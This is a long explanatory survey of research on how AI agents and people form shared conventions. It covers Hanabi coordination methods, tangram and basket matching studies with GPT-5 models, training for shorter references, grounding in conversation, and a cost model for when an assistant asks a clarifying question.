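Suppose a robot has to report one of three faults by moving its arm. The faults occur with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three available movements use 1, 2 and 3 units of energy. If the robot uses the lowest-energy movement for the most common fault and the highest-energy movement for the rarest, a report uses 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 units on average. Every other code uses more, up to 2.5 for the reverse order. Two machines that have never interacted can therefore arrive at the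 same code by minimizing average energy, if both have these figures. If two movements use the same energy, the figures don't determine which fault each one signals, so new partners can't rely on the difference between them.

Bullard and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need a list of symmetries. It trains several pairs of agents by self-play and looks for relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's. It then trains new pairs using Other-Play with these relabellings, and repeats the process until agents do as well with strangers as with their training partners. In their test, a robot moved to a place on a grid and a second agent had to guess its goal from where it stopped. The algorithm did as well as Other-Play given a complete list of the symmetries. The method requires each signal to take the same effort for both sides, and each message to be needed equally often by both, which is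 less likely when one is a person. A movement that takes a robot little energy may be hard for a person to make or notice.

### Choosing among a partner's conventions

An agent can also try to find out which conventions its partner already knows. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue that Other-Play is unrealistic for work with people, who often settle on conventions from their own experience even when a neutral solution exists. But an agent that adopts whatever its partner does may get stuck with a poor convention. They compare the agent to a new cook, who could either fit into a kitchen's routine or suggest a better one. Suggesting a better routine helps only if the other cooks can follow it.

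ConventionPlay trains an agent with two kinds of partner. Some know only one convention, while others can switch between several conventions but not all. The agent can't tell at first which kind of partner it has, so it learns to test the partner by trying a better convention for a few rounds before falling back on the partner's own.

Whether an agent should copy its partner or try a better convention depends on how likely the partner is to switch. Suppose two players in a 20-round game score only when they pull the same lever. The partner keeps pulling a lever worth 4 points, and another lever is worth 10. An agent that copies its partner from the start scores 80. If it instead pulls the better lever for the first five rounds, it scores nothing in those rounds. Over the remaining 15, it scores 150 if the partner then switches, or 60 if the partner doesn't and the agent goes back to copying.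 Trying the better lever gives a higher expected score if the chance that the partner will switch is above 2/9, or about 22%.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the ConventionPlay agent in a repeated lever game, a task of meeting at a landmark and a simulated factory job, all without explicit messages. When some conventions scored higher than others, they report gains of 10–50% with partners that could adapt and losses of 0–5% with partners that couldn't. Their detailed results include at least one larger loss. In one version of the factory job with fixed partners, ConventionPlay scored 74, against 81 for the best competing method. It typically tested a partner with one fixed convention for three to six rounds, while most other methods settled within three. In the factory job, some of the other agents and their partners got stuck, each waiting for the other to commit. All the test partners were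 artificial, and a person might find the testing confusing, or recognise it sooner than a trained agent would.

### The convention gap

A low cross-play score shows that two agents work poorly together, but it doesn't show how much either infers from a hint beyond its literal content. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures this by comparing how often plays fail with how often they would be expected to fail if players knew only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view.

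For each play i, let pᵢ be the probability of failure given this literal information, and let yᵢ be 1 if the play fails and 0 if it succeeds. Over N plays:

Convention gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

In the worked example, hints have established that one of the player's cards is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card can be played only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand or among the discards. Hints have revealed nothing about the player's other cards.

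| Possible card | Copies the player can't see | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight unseen copies would fail, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made eight plays in positions like this and only one failed, the actual failure rate would be 12.5%, a gap of 50 percentage points.

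Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

- the shuffle is fair;
- the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, as when the partner picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or number;
- the player uses only what the game itself has shown, with no outside information about the cards.

Under these conditions, the partner would have been equally likely to act as it did under every shuffle that fits the record of the game. Its actions therefore don't make any of those shuffles more likely than another, and the literal probability is correct for whichever card the player chooses. In about two million simulated plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

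If the first and third conditions hold, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices conveyed extra information, though not necessarily through a convention. A partner who prefers to point out playable cards also produces a positive gap, even without any understanding between the two players. In one simulation, this gap reached 15.5 points. A gap of zero doesn't show that nothing extra was conveyed, because positive and negative gaps can cancel out, and a player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed always has a gap of zero.

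### People, agents and mixed pairs on one scale

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 425 games from the public website hanab.live and to 2,035 games from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues, in which people played with an AI agent. They also simulated 4,900 games between simple agents that follow written rules. The gaps below were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Whose plays | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
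|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI agents | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People playing together did more than choose the safest-looking cards. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card they played. The rule-based agents' gap is small largely because they played cautiously. Literal information alone guaranteed the success of 82% of their plays. When Fukushima and colleagues counted only plays with some literal risk, the gaps were +45.2 for people with people, +25.2 for people with AI agents and −3.5 for the rule-based agents.

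The three groups of games differ in too many ways to show that AI partners caused people's smaller gap. Comparing the AI partners with each other gives stronger evidence, because the 2017 study randomly assigned one to each game. The agent called Outer gave people information they lacked. Intentional chose hints to get the person to take a particular action. Full did the same and also interpreted the person's hints as instructions to play or discard.

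| AI partner | Literal failure probability of people's plays | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took similar literal risks with all three agents but lost far more often with Outer. Two enthusiasts made 53% of the human plays, but the differences remained when their plays were excluded. All 22 people who played at least three games each with Full and with Outer had a larger gap with Full than with Outer.

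Across the whole hand, Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possible cards than the other agents' hints did. But when a person played a card right after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with either of the others. Outer's hints also pointed to playable cards less often. People may have taken a hint as a suggestion to play, which was a less reliable guess with Outer than with the other two agents. The failure rates can't confirm this, because they don't show what the players were thinking.

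People with AI partners also did worse than chance on some plays. When they played a card that no hint had pointed to, the literal failure probability was 72%, but 84% of the plays failed. When people played together, the literal failure probability for such cards was 69%, but only 22% of the plays failed. People may have seen a meaning in the AI agents' behaviour that wasn't there. Another possible explanation is that the agents tended to point out playable cards, which would make the cards they left out worse than average.

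### Hints about one card that mean another

Fukushima and Puphal looked at where this extra information appears in the human games. When players played a card right after a colour hint pointed to it, the gap between the literal failure probability and the actual failure rate was about 40 points, both for people and for level 5 off-belief agents. At level 5, these plays had a literal failure probability of 41% but failed only 0.8% of the time. Neither group had learned from the other, yet both treated a colour hint as a signal to play.

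The groups differed most when a player responded to a hint about one card by playing another. In the human games, players made 193 such plays immediately after a colour hint, using a card that no hint had ever pointed to. Based only on the literal information in the hints, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. This fits a convention that players call the finesse, in which the partner responds to a hint about one card by playing another, whose position in the hand the convention fixes in advance. Level 5 rarely made such plays and gained little from them when it did. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that agents trained this way may be unable to learn the finesse, because each level bases its reading of hints on a policy that never used them like this.

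The players come from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so these figures don't describe casual players. Pairs with almost no shared history in the data still had a gap of 22 points, close to the overall 26, which suggests that they already had much of their common ground, perhaps from this teaching. A second collection of 1,858 games showed the same pattern, but it came from the same community.

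Level 5 averaged 24.16 points and the human games averaged 18.52, even though the human games had the larger gap, so a larger gap doesn't mean better play. The gap also doesn't measure how much a particular convention adds to the score. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint pointed to it, the agents lost about two points, because they often played the same card a turn later. Blocking eight kinds of risky play together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the total of 0.77 from blocking each separately.

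Bots trained to imitate people reproduced the conventions that people and agents share but not the ones that only people used. An agent that does well with such a bot may still misread real players. None of the AI agents in these comparisons is a current language model, so we can't tell from the figures how large the gap would be for people playing with one.

### Scores and preferences with human partners

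Few of these results come from live play between people and agents trained for zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club each play one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players knew the game but were not experts, and nobody told them how the agents worked. In this test, teams kept their points after losing all three lives.

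| AI partner | Average score with people | Games lost by running out of lives |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play agent | 15.75 | 45% |
| Self-play agent | 9.15 | 85% |

On 15 of the 20 decks, the person playing with the Other-Play agent scored higher than a different person playing the same deck with the self-play agent, and two decks were ties. This is a large difference for a small test, but even the teams with the Other-Play agent lost all their lives in almost half their games. Some agents failed completely with strangers, but the self-play agent averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points. It still scored less than half that with people. Good cross-play among agents made by one method is therefore weak evidence that people will understand them.

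The choice of partner also made a large difference to the score in Eger and colleagues' games. Under the standard rule that losing all lives means a score of 0, Fukushima and colleagues calculate that people averaged 12.1 points with Intentional and 2.9 with Outer.

Developers cannot tell from scores alone which AI partners people prefer. According to Fukushima and colleagues, Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that people preferred rule-based Hanabi agents to agents trained by reinforcement learning, although their scores were similar.

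In 2019, Liang and colleagues collected 246 completed surveys from people who had played with one of two agents. Of those whose partner chose hints for what they would imply as well as for their literal content, 41% thought it was human, compared with 24% of those whose partner chose hints by a measure of information. This suggests that people notice when a partner's hints carry implied meanings, but a partner can seem human without playing well or being easy to work with. In 2024, Attig and colleagues compared how cooperative a rule-based agent and a trained agent seemed to people, which also measures perception rather than score.

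## How partners build shared names during a task

Skilled Hanabi players rely mostly on conventions they learned before the game. Many teams also have to talk about things that have no shared name, such as one valve among several that look alike, and agree on names as they work. People do this quickly with each other. In 2026, several experiments tested whether AI models can do it with people and with copies of themselves.

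### The matching task

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, used a task that the psychologists Krauss and Glucksberg had devised. Two students sat with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes that have no standard names. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had them in a random order and had to rearrange them to match. They could talk as much as they liked, and did the task six times with the same figures in new orders.

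Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, follow one figure through that experiment.

| Round | How the director described the figure | Words used by both partners | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who seems to be climbing stairs, with one foot far above the other | 54 | 6 |
| 3 | "The person climbing the stairs" | 11 | 2 |
| 6 | "Stair climber" | 4 | 2 |

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that people in conversation work together to establish what a description refers to. The speaker presents a description, and the partner accepts it, corrects it or asks for more until both believe that the partner has understood. In round 1, for example, the matcher asked whether the figure had a diamond on its right side. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast this process with what they call the literary model, which they reject. In that model, the speaker alone is responsible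 for choosing words that pick out the right thing, like someone writing for distant readers. Once the director and matcher had both accepted a description, it was part of their common ground, and the director could take it for granted next time.

Brennan and Clark later called such an agreement a conceptual pact. A pact is a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to describe a particular thing. Many AI researchers call pacts "ad hoc conventions", but unlike an ordinary convention, which a whole community shares, a pact may be useless with anyone else.

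### Why shorter descriptions are not enough

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark tested whether directors use fewer words simply because they are practised, tired or bored. They changed the matcher after six rounds. The new matcher had spent those rounds in one of four places, and the director knew which.

| Where the second matcher had been | Director's words per figure, last round with the first matcher | First round with the second matcher |
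|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, seeing and hearing everything | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| In another room, seeing and hearing everything by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| In the same room, hearing the talk but not seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Away, doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Directors used almost four times as many words with a newcomer, so practice alone had not shortened their descriptions. Practice did help somewhat, since these directors finished the first round with the newcomer in 196 seconds, compared with 304 seconds with the original matcher. The first two rows also illustrate the difference between shared information and common ground. Matchers who had watched by video had seen and heard as much as those beside the director, but directors explained more to them. The video group came from a different university, although it had worked about as fast as the others until the change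 of partner.

Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, ruled out fatigue in another way. In their online game, 151 pairs described tangrams to each other over five blocks. Five figures came up in every block, and another five came up only once. Descriptions shortened much more for the repeated figures, so the shortening was not just due to people losing patience.

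Ji and colleagues also asked whether a pact applies to only one thing, like a person's name, or reflects a shared way of seeing that extends to similar things. Before and after the game, each partner described 20 other figures, including two lookalikes for each figure in the game. Partners had never discussed the lookalikes, but they described them more similarly to each other after the game than before. The more a new figure resembled one from the game, the closer its description was to the one used in the game.

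The effect was small, at 0.03 on a measure where identical descriptions score 1. It is also less certain that repeated discussion caused it. Alignment seemed to grow more for lookalikes of the repeated figures than for those of figures discussed only once. One statistical test supported that difference, but the estimated range for the difference included zero.

### People and GPT-5.2 matching baskets

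In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the matching task for people and GPT-5.2, a model that can read images as well as text. A director and a matcher chatted by text to put pictures of 12 baskets in order. The matcher also had a few extra baskets, so that the last ones could not be placed by elimination. Each of the 89 pairs did four rounds with the same baskets and kept the same roles.

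| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

Human pairs reached over 90% by the last round and used fewer words each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by round 3. Another identified a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which a stranger would not understand.

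Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies began with about three times as many words as human pairs and did not use fewer as the task went on. When a person directed and GPT-5.2 matched, the pair used more words and turns than any other kind of pair, but accuracy didn't improve. In one of these dialogues, the model asked whether a rabbit-shaped basket had little feet, and the director began to mention the feet. By round 4, the director had settled on describing it as a front-facing rabbit with feet. The model confirmed the choice but again mentioned the red eyes from an earlier description.

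Accuracy fell most steeply when GPT-5.2 directed a person. It dropped 15 points a round, enough to take a pair from 85% to about 40% by round 4. After the first round, the model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order, so even a perfect matcher would have put them in the wrong places. It also kept introducing new words for familiar baskets. In one dialogue, a person and the model spent two rounds working out which of two similar baskets had a thin dark band under the rim. When that basket came up again in round 3, the model described a cat's head. Zeng and colleagues don't separate the effect of changing the words from the effect of describing baskets out of order, which isn't a failure to keep a shared name. The 15-point fall therefore overstates how much accuracy these pairs lost by not keeping shared names.

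Zeng and colleagues turned the model's reasoning off in the main experiment so it would reply quickly. They then ran small follow-ups with pairs of models, repeating each condition at most twice.

| Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| No reasoning, simpler prompt | 100% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
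| Low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium reasoning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Accuracy doesn't rise steadily here, so Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground. But accuracy had little room to rise, and one misplaced basket lowers it by 8 points. Accuracy declined steadily in the main experiment but not in any of the three conditions with reasoning, which suggests that the lack of reasoning caused part of the decline. Reasoning did not make the models concise, however. At the medium setting, they used more words in round 4 than in round 1.

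Pairs of different models did worse. The pair of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 50% by round 4, whichever model directed. The pair of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 never got above 63% with either model directing.

### People and GPT-5 matching tangrams

A month later, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result for pairs of models. Each pair saw a grid of ten tangrams for 50 turns, and each figure was the target five times. On each turn, the director wrote one description and the matcher chose a figure. Both then saw the target and the matcher's choice, and they swapped roles. The model was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. After exclusions, the data covered 109 people, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

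Human pairs improved from 81% in the first block of ten turns to 93% in the last, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies started at 56% but reached 86% in the second block and 99% by the fourth, while their messages hardly shortened, from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%, with messages of around 30 words.

People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues used a smaller model to sort the descriptions into analogies, such as "the ice skater", geometric accounts of the shapes, and mixtures of the two. In human pairs, 68% were analogies and 12% were geometric. In AI pairs, 5% were analogies, 38% were geometric and 57% were mixed.

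In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Messages in human-AI pairs were then as short as those in human pairs, and 59% of the people who played with this version took it for a person. The human-AI pairs were slightly more accurate than with the original prompt, but still much less accurate than human pairs. When two copies of GPT-5 played together with the same instructions, they were both brief and highly accurate, so the short descriptions carried enough information for another copy of GPT-5 but often not for a person.

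### Why the AI pairs improved in one study and declined in the other

Both studies found that mixed pairs do much worse than human pairs. Their results for pairs of models conflict, possibly because of the many differences in their designs.

| | Zeng and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | After each round of 12 baskets | After every turn, showing the target and the choice |
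| Roles | Fixed | Swapped every turn |
| Conversation | Free chat | One description, then one choice |
| Model and reasoning | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5, low |
| Prompt | Long, with rules on how to communicate | The instructions people received, plus the reply format |
| First-round accuracy of AI pairs | 92% | 56% |

Immediate feedback probably helped the AI pairs in the tangram game. Suppose a matcher reads a 58-word description of a figure, picks the wrong one and then sees the right one. When nearly the same description appears ten turns later, the matcher only has to recall which figure it went with. Language models are well suited to this because they can access everything in the conversation. The AI pairs made their biggest gain, 30 points, as soon as they had seen the answer for each figure once, which is consistent with this explanation.

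Swapping roles may also have helped. A model that has just worked out what a description refers to can reuse that description on its next turn as director. In the basket game, the director never had to interpret anyone else's names.

The prompt in the basket game may have discouraged the models from reusing names. One line described the feedback from the previous round as showing "different baskets", although the same 12 came back every round in a new order. The follow-up used a simpler prompt without the communication rules but apparently kept this line. The original prompt also required the director to get each basket confirmed before moving on, which accounts for some of the extra words.

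Initial accuracy also matters. The AI pairs identified nearly all the baskets from long descriptions on the first attempt, so a shared history could add little to their accuracy. They had much more room to improve with tangrams.

Nobody has varied these features one at a time with the same model and figures. Feedback and reasoning seem the most likely explanations, because the tangram scores jumped right after the first feedback and the decline with baskets largely disappeared once the models could reason. But reasoning doesn't guarantee stable performance. In a third experiment, pairs of GPT-5 copies with high reasoning effort identified the right tangram in 95% of rounds but made more of their mistakes late in the game.

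### Adapting to a partner or repeating text

The third experiment, in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), examined why two copies of a model use the same words. They may have agreed on those words, or each may have been going to use them with any partner, and accuracy can't show which.

Wang and colleagues compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with 42 human pairs from an existing collection of tangram games. They also built artificial pairs by matching a round from one real pair with a round from another that covered the same figure at a similar stage. The members of an artificial pair had both discussed the figure before, but never with each other. If real partners share more wording than artificial ones, the difference must come from something in their joint history.

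For people, about one turn in five contained wording the partners shared, and the odds of this were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For GPT-5, shared wording appeared in 97.9% of turns in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones.

A model's turn averaged 59 words, compared with 7 for a person. Two long descriptions of the same figure will almost always have some phrase in common, so the measure was close to its maximum even without a shared history. When Wang and colleagues counted how much shared wording the models used in each round, real pairs used slightly more than artificial ones in the middle of the game. The models also had fewer chances to form pacts. Their sessions ended as soon as a director gave away a figure's label, so they referred to each figure 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. Overlapping words are therefore poor evidence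 of a pact between models, but the results don't show that models can't form one.

The same caution applies to the tangram game in which Jones and colleagues found twice as much overlap in AI pairs as in human pairs. They divided the number of words that two successive descriptions shared by the total number of different words across both. If a director cuts a 20-word description to six of its words, the score is 6/20, or 0.3, whereas a director who repeats all 20 words scores 1. Shortening a description therefore lowers the score, even though people shorten their descriptions when they form a pact. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by dividing by the length of the new description only, which would give both directors a score of 1. They then had to look at length separately to distinguish forming a pact from repeating the full description.

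The jump from 56% to 86% shows that GPT-5 used the history of the game. It could have done this by storing pairs of descriptions and figures, without modeling what its partner knew.

### Training models to use shorter names

To shorten a description, a speaker needs both a reason and a partner who will understand the short version. Suppose the inspection robot has to ask Omar to check one of several valves, and a misunderstanding wastes as much time as saying 100 words. A 30-word description works 95% of the time with anyone. A three-word name works 95% of the time with a partner who helped coin it, but only 60% with a stranger.

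| Message | Cost of the words | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, to anyone | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Name, to the partner who knows it | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Name, to a stranger | 3 | 40 | 43 |

The name is the robot's best choice when it speaks to a partner, but its worst when it speaks to a stranger. If using more words carries no penalty, the name and the long description are equally good for a partner, with an expected penalty of 5 each, so the robot has no reason to change what it says.

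Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models on the trade-off between being understood and being brief. In simulated games, a speaker model wrote four descriptions of one image from a set of four, and a listener model guessed which image each one described. The training taught the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had worked over any that were longer or had failed.

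The trained model then described images to people, who saw the right answer after each choice. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and people's success rate rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and their success rate rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to the comparison models.

Training had to reward both success and brevity. A model trained only on success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% during the game. A model trained only on brevity wrote messages so short that an AI listener did little better than chance. Vaduguru and colleagues also warn that a model aiming to be as brief as possible might leave out something the other person needs to know.

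Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used television scripts instead of simulated games. They collected more than 11,000 examples in which a character first refers to something with a long phrase and later with a shorter one. They trained models to keep the full phrase for a first mention, when the listener wouldn't yet know the short one, and to prefer the short phrase after that.

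In a test by Hua and colleagues, a speaker repeatedly described everyday objects without naming them. A waterbed might start as "the mattress that is filled with liquid" and become "the liquid-filled mattress". Over six rounds, a trained version of Google's Gemma shortened its messages from 42 characters to 31, and a trained version of Meta's Llama went from 48 to 42. People got down to 17. The comparison slightly favors people, because the researchers excluded the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, apparently after misreading the instructions. The listener was always a model, so the results don't show how well people would have understood the shorter messages.

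Both methods produced models that shorten their own messages. Neither method was tested on whether the model would adopt a name proposed by a person, as partners in the matching task routinely do.

### Why people and models fail to agree on names

Models are wordy because a model trained only to succeed isn't penalized for adding detail, whereas people have to type and read every word. But wordiness can't be the main reason mixed pairs make mistakes. When Jones and colleagues used a prompt that made GPT-5 as brief as a person, most of the gap in accuracy remained, and training on length alone made accuracy collapse. People may also add to the problem, because they wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people.

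Differences in how people and models see the figures would explain more of the evidence, including why GPT-5 works well with itself and people work well with each other, but mixed pairs struggle even when their messages are short. They would also help explain why GPT-5.2 did worse with Gemini and Claude than with a copy of itself. The brief version of GPT-5 used analogies about as often as people did, but a person may not see a leaping dancer in a figure that the model describes as one. Vaduguru and colleagues' results also support this explanation. Before training their model to be brief about tangrams, they had trained its image-processing part on human-written descriptions, because it could not tell the figures apart well enough in words. The model may have succeeded with people partly because it had learned what people see in such shapes. No one has tested this directly, for example by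 giving the same training to the model in a mixed pair and changing nothing else.

A model might also fail because it doesn't keep track of what its current partner has accepted. This could explain why GPT-5.2 often renamed familiar baskets. In the tangram task, directors normally reused more of a description's words if it had succeeded than if it had failed. GPT-5 did so when its partner was another copy, but not reliably when its partner was a person. With the prompt for humanlike brevity, it did reuse more words after a success, but accuracy still lagged behind that of human pairs. Better tracking therefore doesn't seem to be enough if the partners see different things in the figure.

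Developers could also build the tracking in rather than rely on a model to learn it. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a matcher that keeps separate records of the pacts that partners have settled, are still negotiating and have ruled out. A person could inspect these records to see which names the machine treats as agreed. So far the matcher only interprets what a human director writes. It doesn't propose or negotiate names, so it covers only the receiver's half of the process that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs described.

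## Checking understanding and repairing misunderstandings

A machine that records which names its partner has accepted must be able to tell when the partner accepts one. People look for evidence of acceptance throughout a conversation, mostly without noticing, and this lets them catch many misunderstandings before anyone acts on them.

### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Brennan divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the sender presents a message to the receiver. In the acceptance phase, the receiver gives evidence of having understood it, and the sender accepts that evidence as sufficient. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". According to Clark and Brennan, he has not succeeded in asking his question until she has cleared up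 its last words.

A receiver may fail to notice a message, notice it without hearing it correctly, hear it correctly without understanding it, or understand it. In one exchange, a woman apparently understood the start of a question but heard the end without understanding it.

Partners keep working on a message until they both believe that the receiver has understood it well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion. This criterion varies with the task, and partners may apply different standards. When a father teaches his five-year-old son to work a machine, the son may think he has understood long before his father thinks so.

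Some theories assume that senders take understanding for granted unless they see a sign of trouble. Clark and Brennan argue that people want more than that, and describe three common kinds of positive evidence:

- an acknowledgement, such as "uh huh" or a nod;
- a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question;
- continued attention, as when a listener keeps looking at the speaker.

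An acknowledgement shows only that the receiver thinks she has understood. A relevant next turn is usually better evidence, because it also shows how she understood the message.

A relevant next turn accepts the previous message and moves the conversation on at the same time, and continued attention signals acceptance without needing a reply. In practice, this prevents the endless series of acceptances that could otherwise follow, since even "uh huh" is a message that somebody would have to accept.

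Partners also try to minimize the total work they both do between the start of a contribution and its acceptance, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker may offer a rough description in a questioning tone and let the listener correct it, because finding the perfect words alone would take longer. An expert explaining how to assemble a pump named one part, waited for "okay", and then said where to put it.

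### Echo and paraphrase

Omar and the robot numbered the days differently. Repeating "3" could not have revealed this, but a paraphrase such as "3, that is Thursday" would have.

An echo repeats the message, so it shows that the right symbols arrived but not how the receiver interpreted them. A paraphrase states what the receiver took the message to mean. It can reveal a misreading only if it uses a different expression that both sides understand in the same way and whose meaning doesn't depend on the disputed code. New wording alone isn't enough. "The day after day 2" would sound right to Omar and still mean Thursday to the robot. Likewise, Ruth's assistant could have replied "I've moved it forward by sixty minutes" without revealing whether it had moved the call earlier or later.

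Repeating what someone said works well when the only danger is mishearing, as with numbers whose meaning is already clear. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. In another call that Clark and Brennan quote, a man gives his address as 49 Skipton Place, the listener repeats "forty-one", and the man corrects it at once. When people need to agree on which person or thing they are discussing, they often use another description instead. For example, one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park" and the other asks whether that is Joe Wright.

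Practitioners interviewed by Vishwarupe and colleagues use a similar check when building systems on language models. They ask the system to restate its assumptions, summarise the state of the task or indicate where it is uncertain. This will catch few misreadings if the system merely repeats the user's words. Asking for a consequence, such as the new time of the call, is a better test.

### How the medium changes the cost

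The effort of checking depends on how partners communicate. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that matter.

| Medium | Same surroundings | See each other | Hear each other | Receive messages as the other produces them | Send at the same time | Keep turns in order | Reread messages | Revise before sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
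| Telephone | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Typed chat | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Face to face, people can nod to show they understand with almost no effort. In typed chat, an "okay" takes effort to type and may arrive while the other person is writing something else. Misunderstandings are harder to repair by email because the receiver may have acted on the message before the correction arrives. People therefore plan emails more carefully and rely less on the other person for help.

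Clark and Brennan divide the effort of reaching mutual understanding into eleven kinds, which they call costs. The sender plans and produces a message, the receiver takes it in and understands it, and both deal with the rest, including delays, changes of speaker and repairs. When one partner is a language model, the effort is very uneven, because the model can produce long messages easily but the person still needs time to read them.

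When a helper can see the work, the pair can check understanding with much less talk. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people repaired a bicycle with a helper. Pairs in the same place finished about 25% faster than remote pairs, and adding video to a remote audio link did not significantly improve performance. A view of the work area is often more useful than a view of the partner's face, because the helper can see a wrong move and know at once that the worker has misunderstood.

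### When a question is worth asking

A receiver who is unsure of a message can act on its best guess or ask first. Let q be the probability that the guess is right, L the cost of acting on a misreading, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. Guessing costs (1 − q)L on average and asking costs c, so the receiver should ask when

(1 − q)L > c.

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to send the board "the latest budget". The finance director approved one version on Monday, and Ruth edited a draft on Tuesday. The assistant thinks she means the approved version, and in cases like this it is right 90% of the time. If it sends the wrong file, Ruth will spend 60 minutes fixing the mistake. Answering a question will take her two minutes, including the interruption. Guessing would take up 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes of her time on average, which is longer than answering the question, so the assistant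 should ask. If the file were going to a colleague and a mistake would take only 10 minutes to fix, the average would fall to 1 minute and the assistant should send the file without asking.

For the board's budget, asking is worthwhile as long as q is below 1 − 2/60, or about 97%. Now suppose the assistant is still right 90% of the time but estimates that it is right 98% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes from guessing, less than the 2 minutes a question takes, so it doesn't ask. Over 100 such requests, its mistakes take 600 minutes of Ruth's time, while questions would have taken 200. The assistant also misses the answers that would have shown whether its guesses were right and could have corrected its overconfidence. The risk is greatest with familiar words such as "forward".

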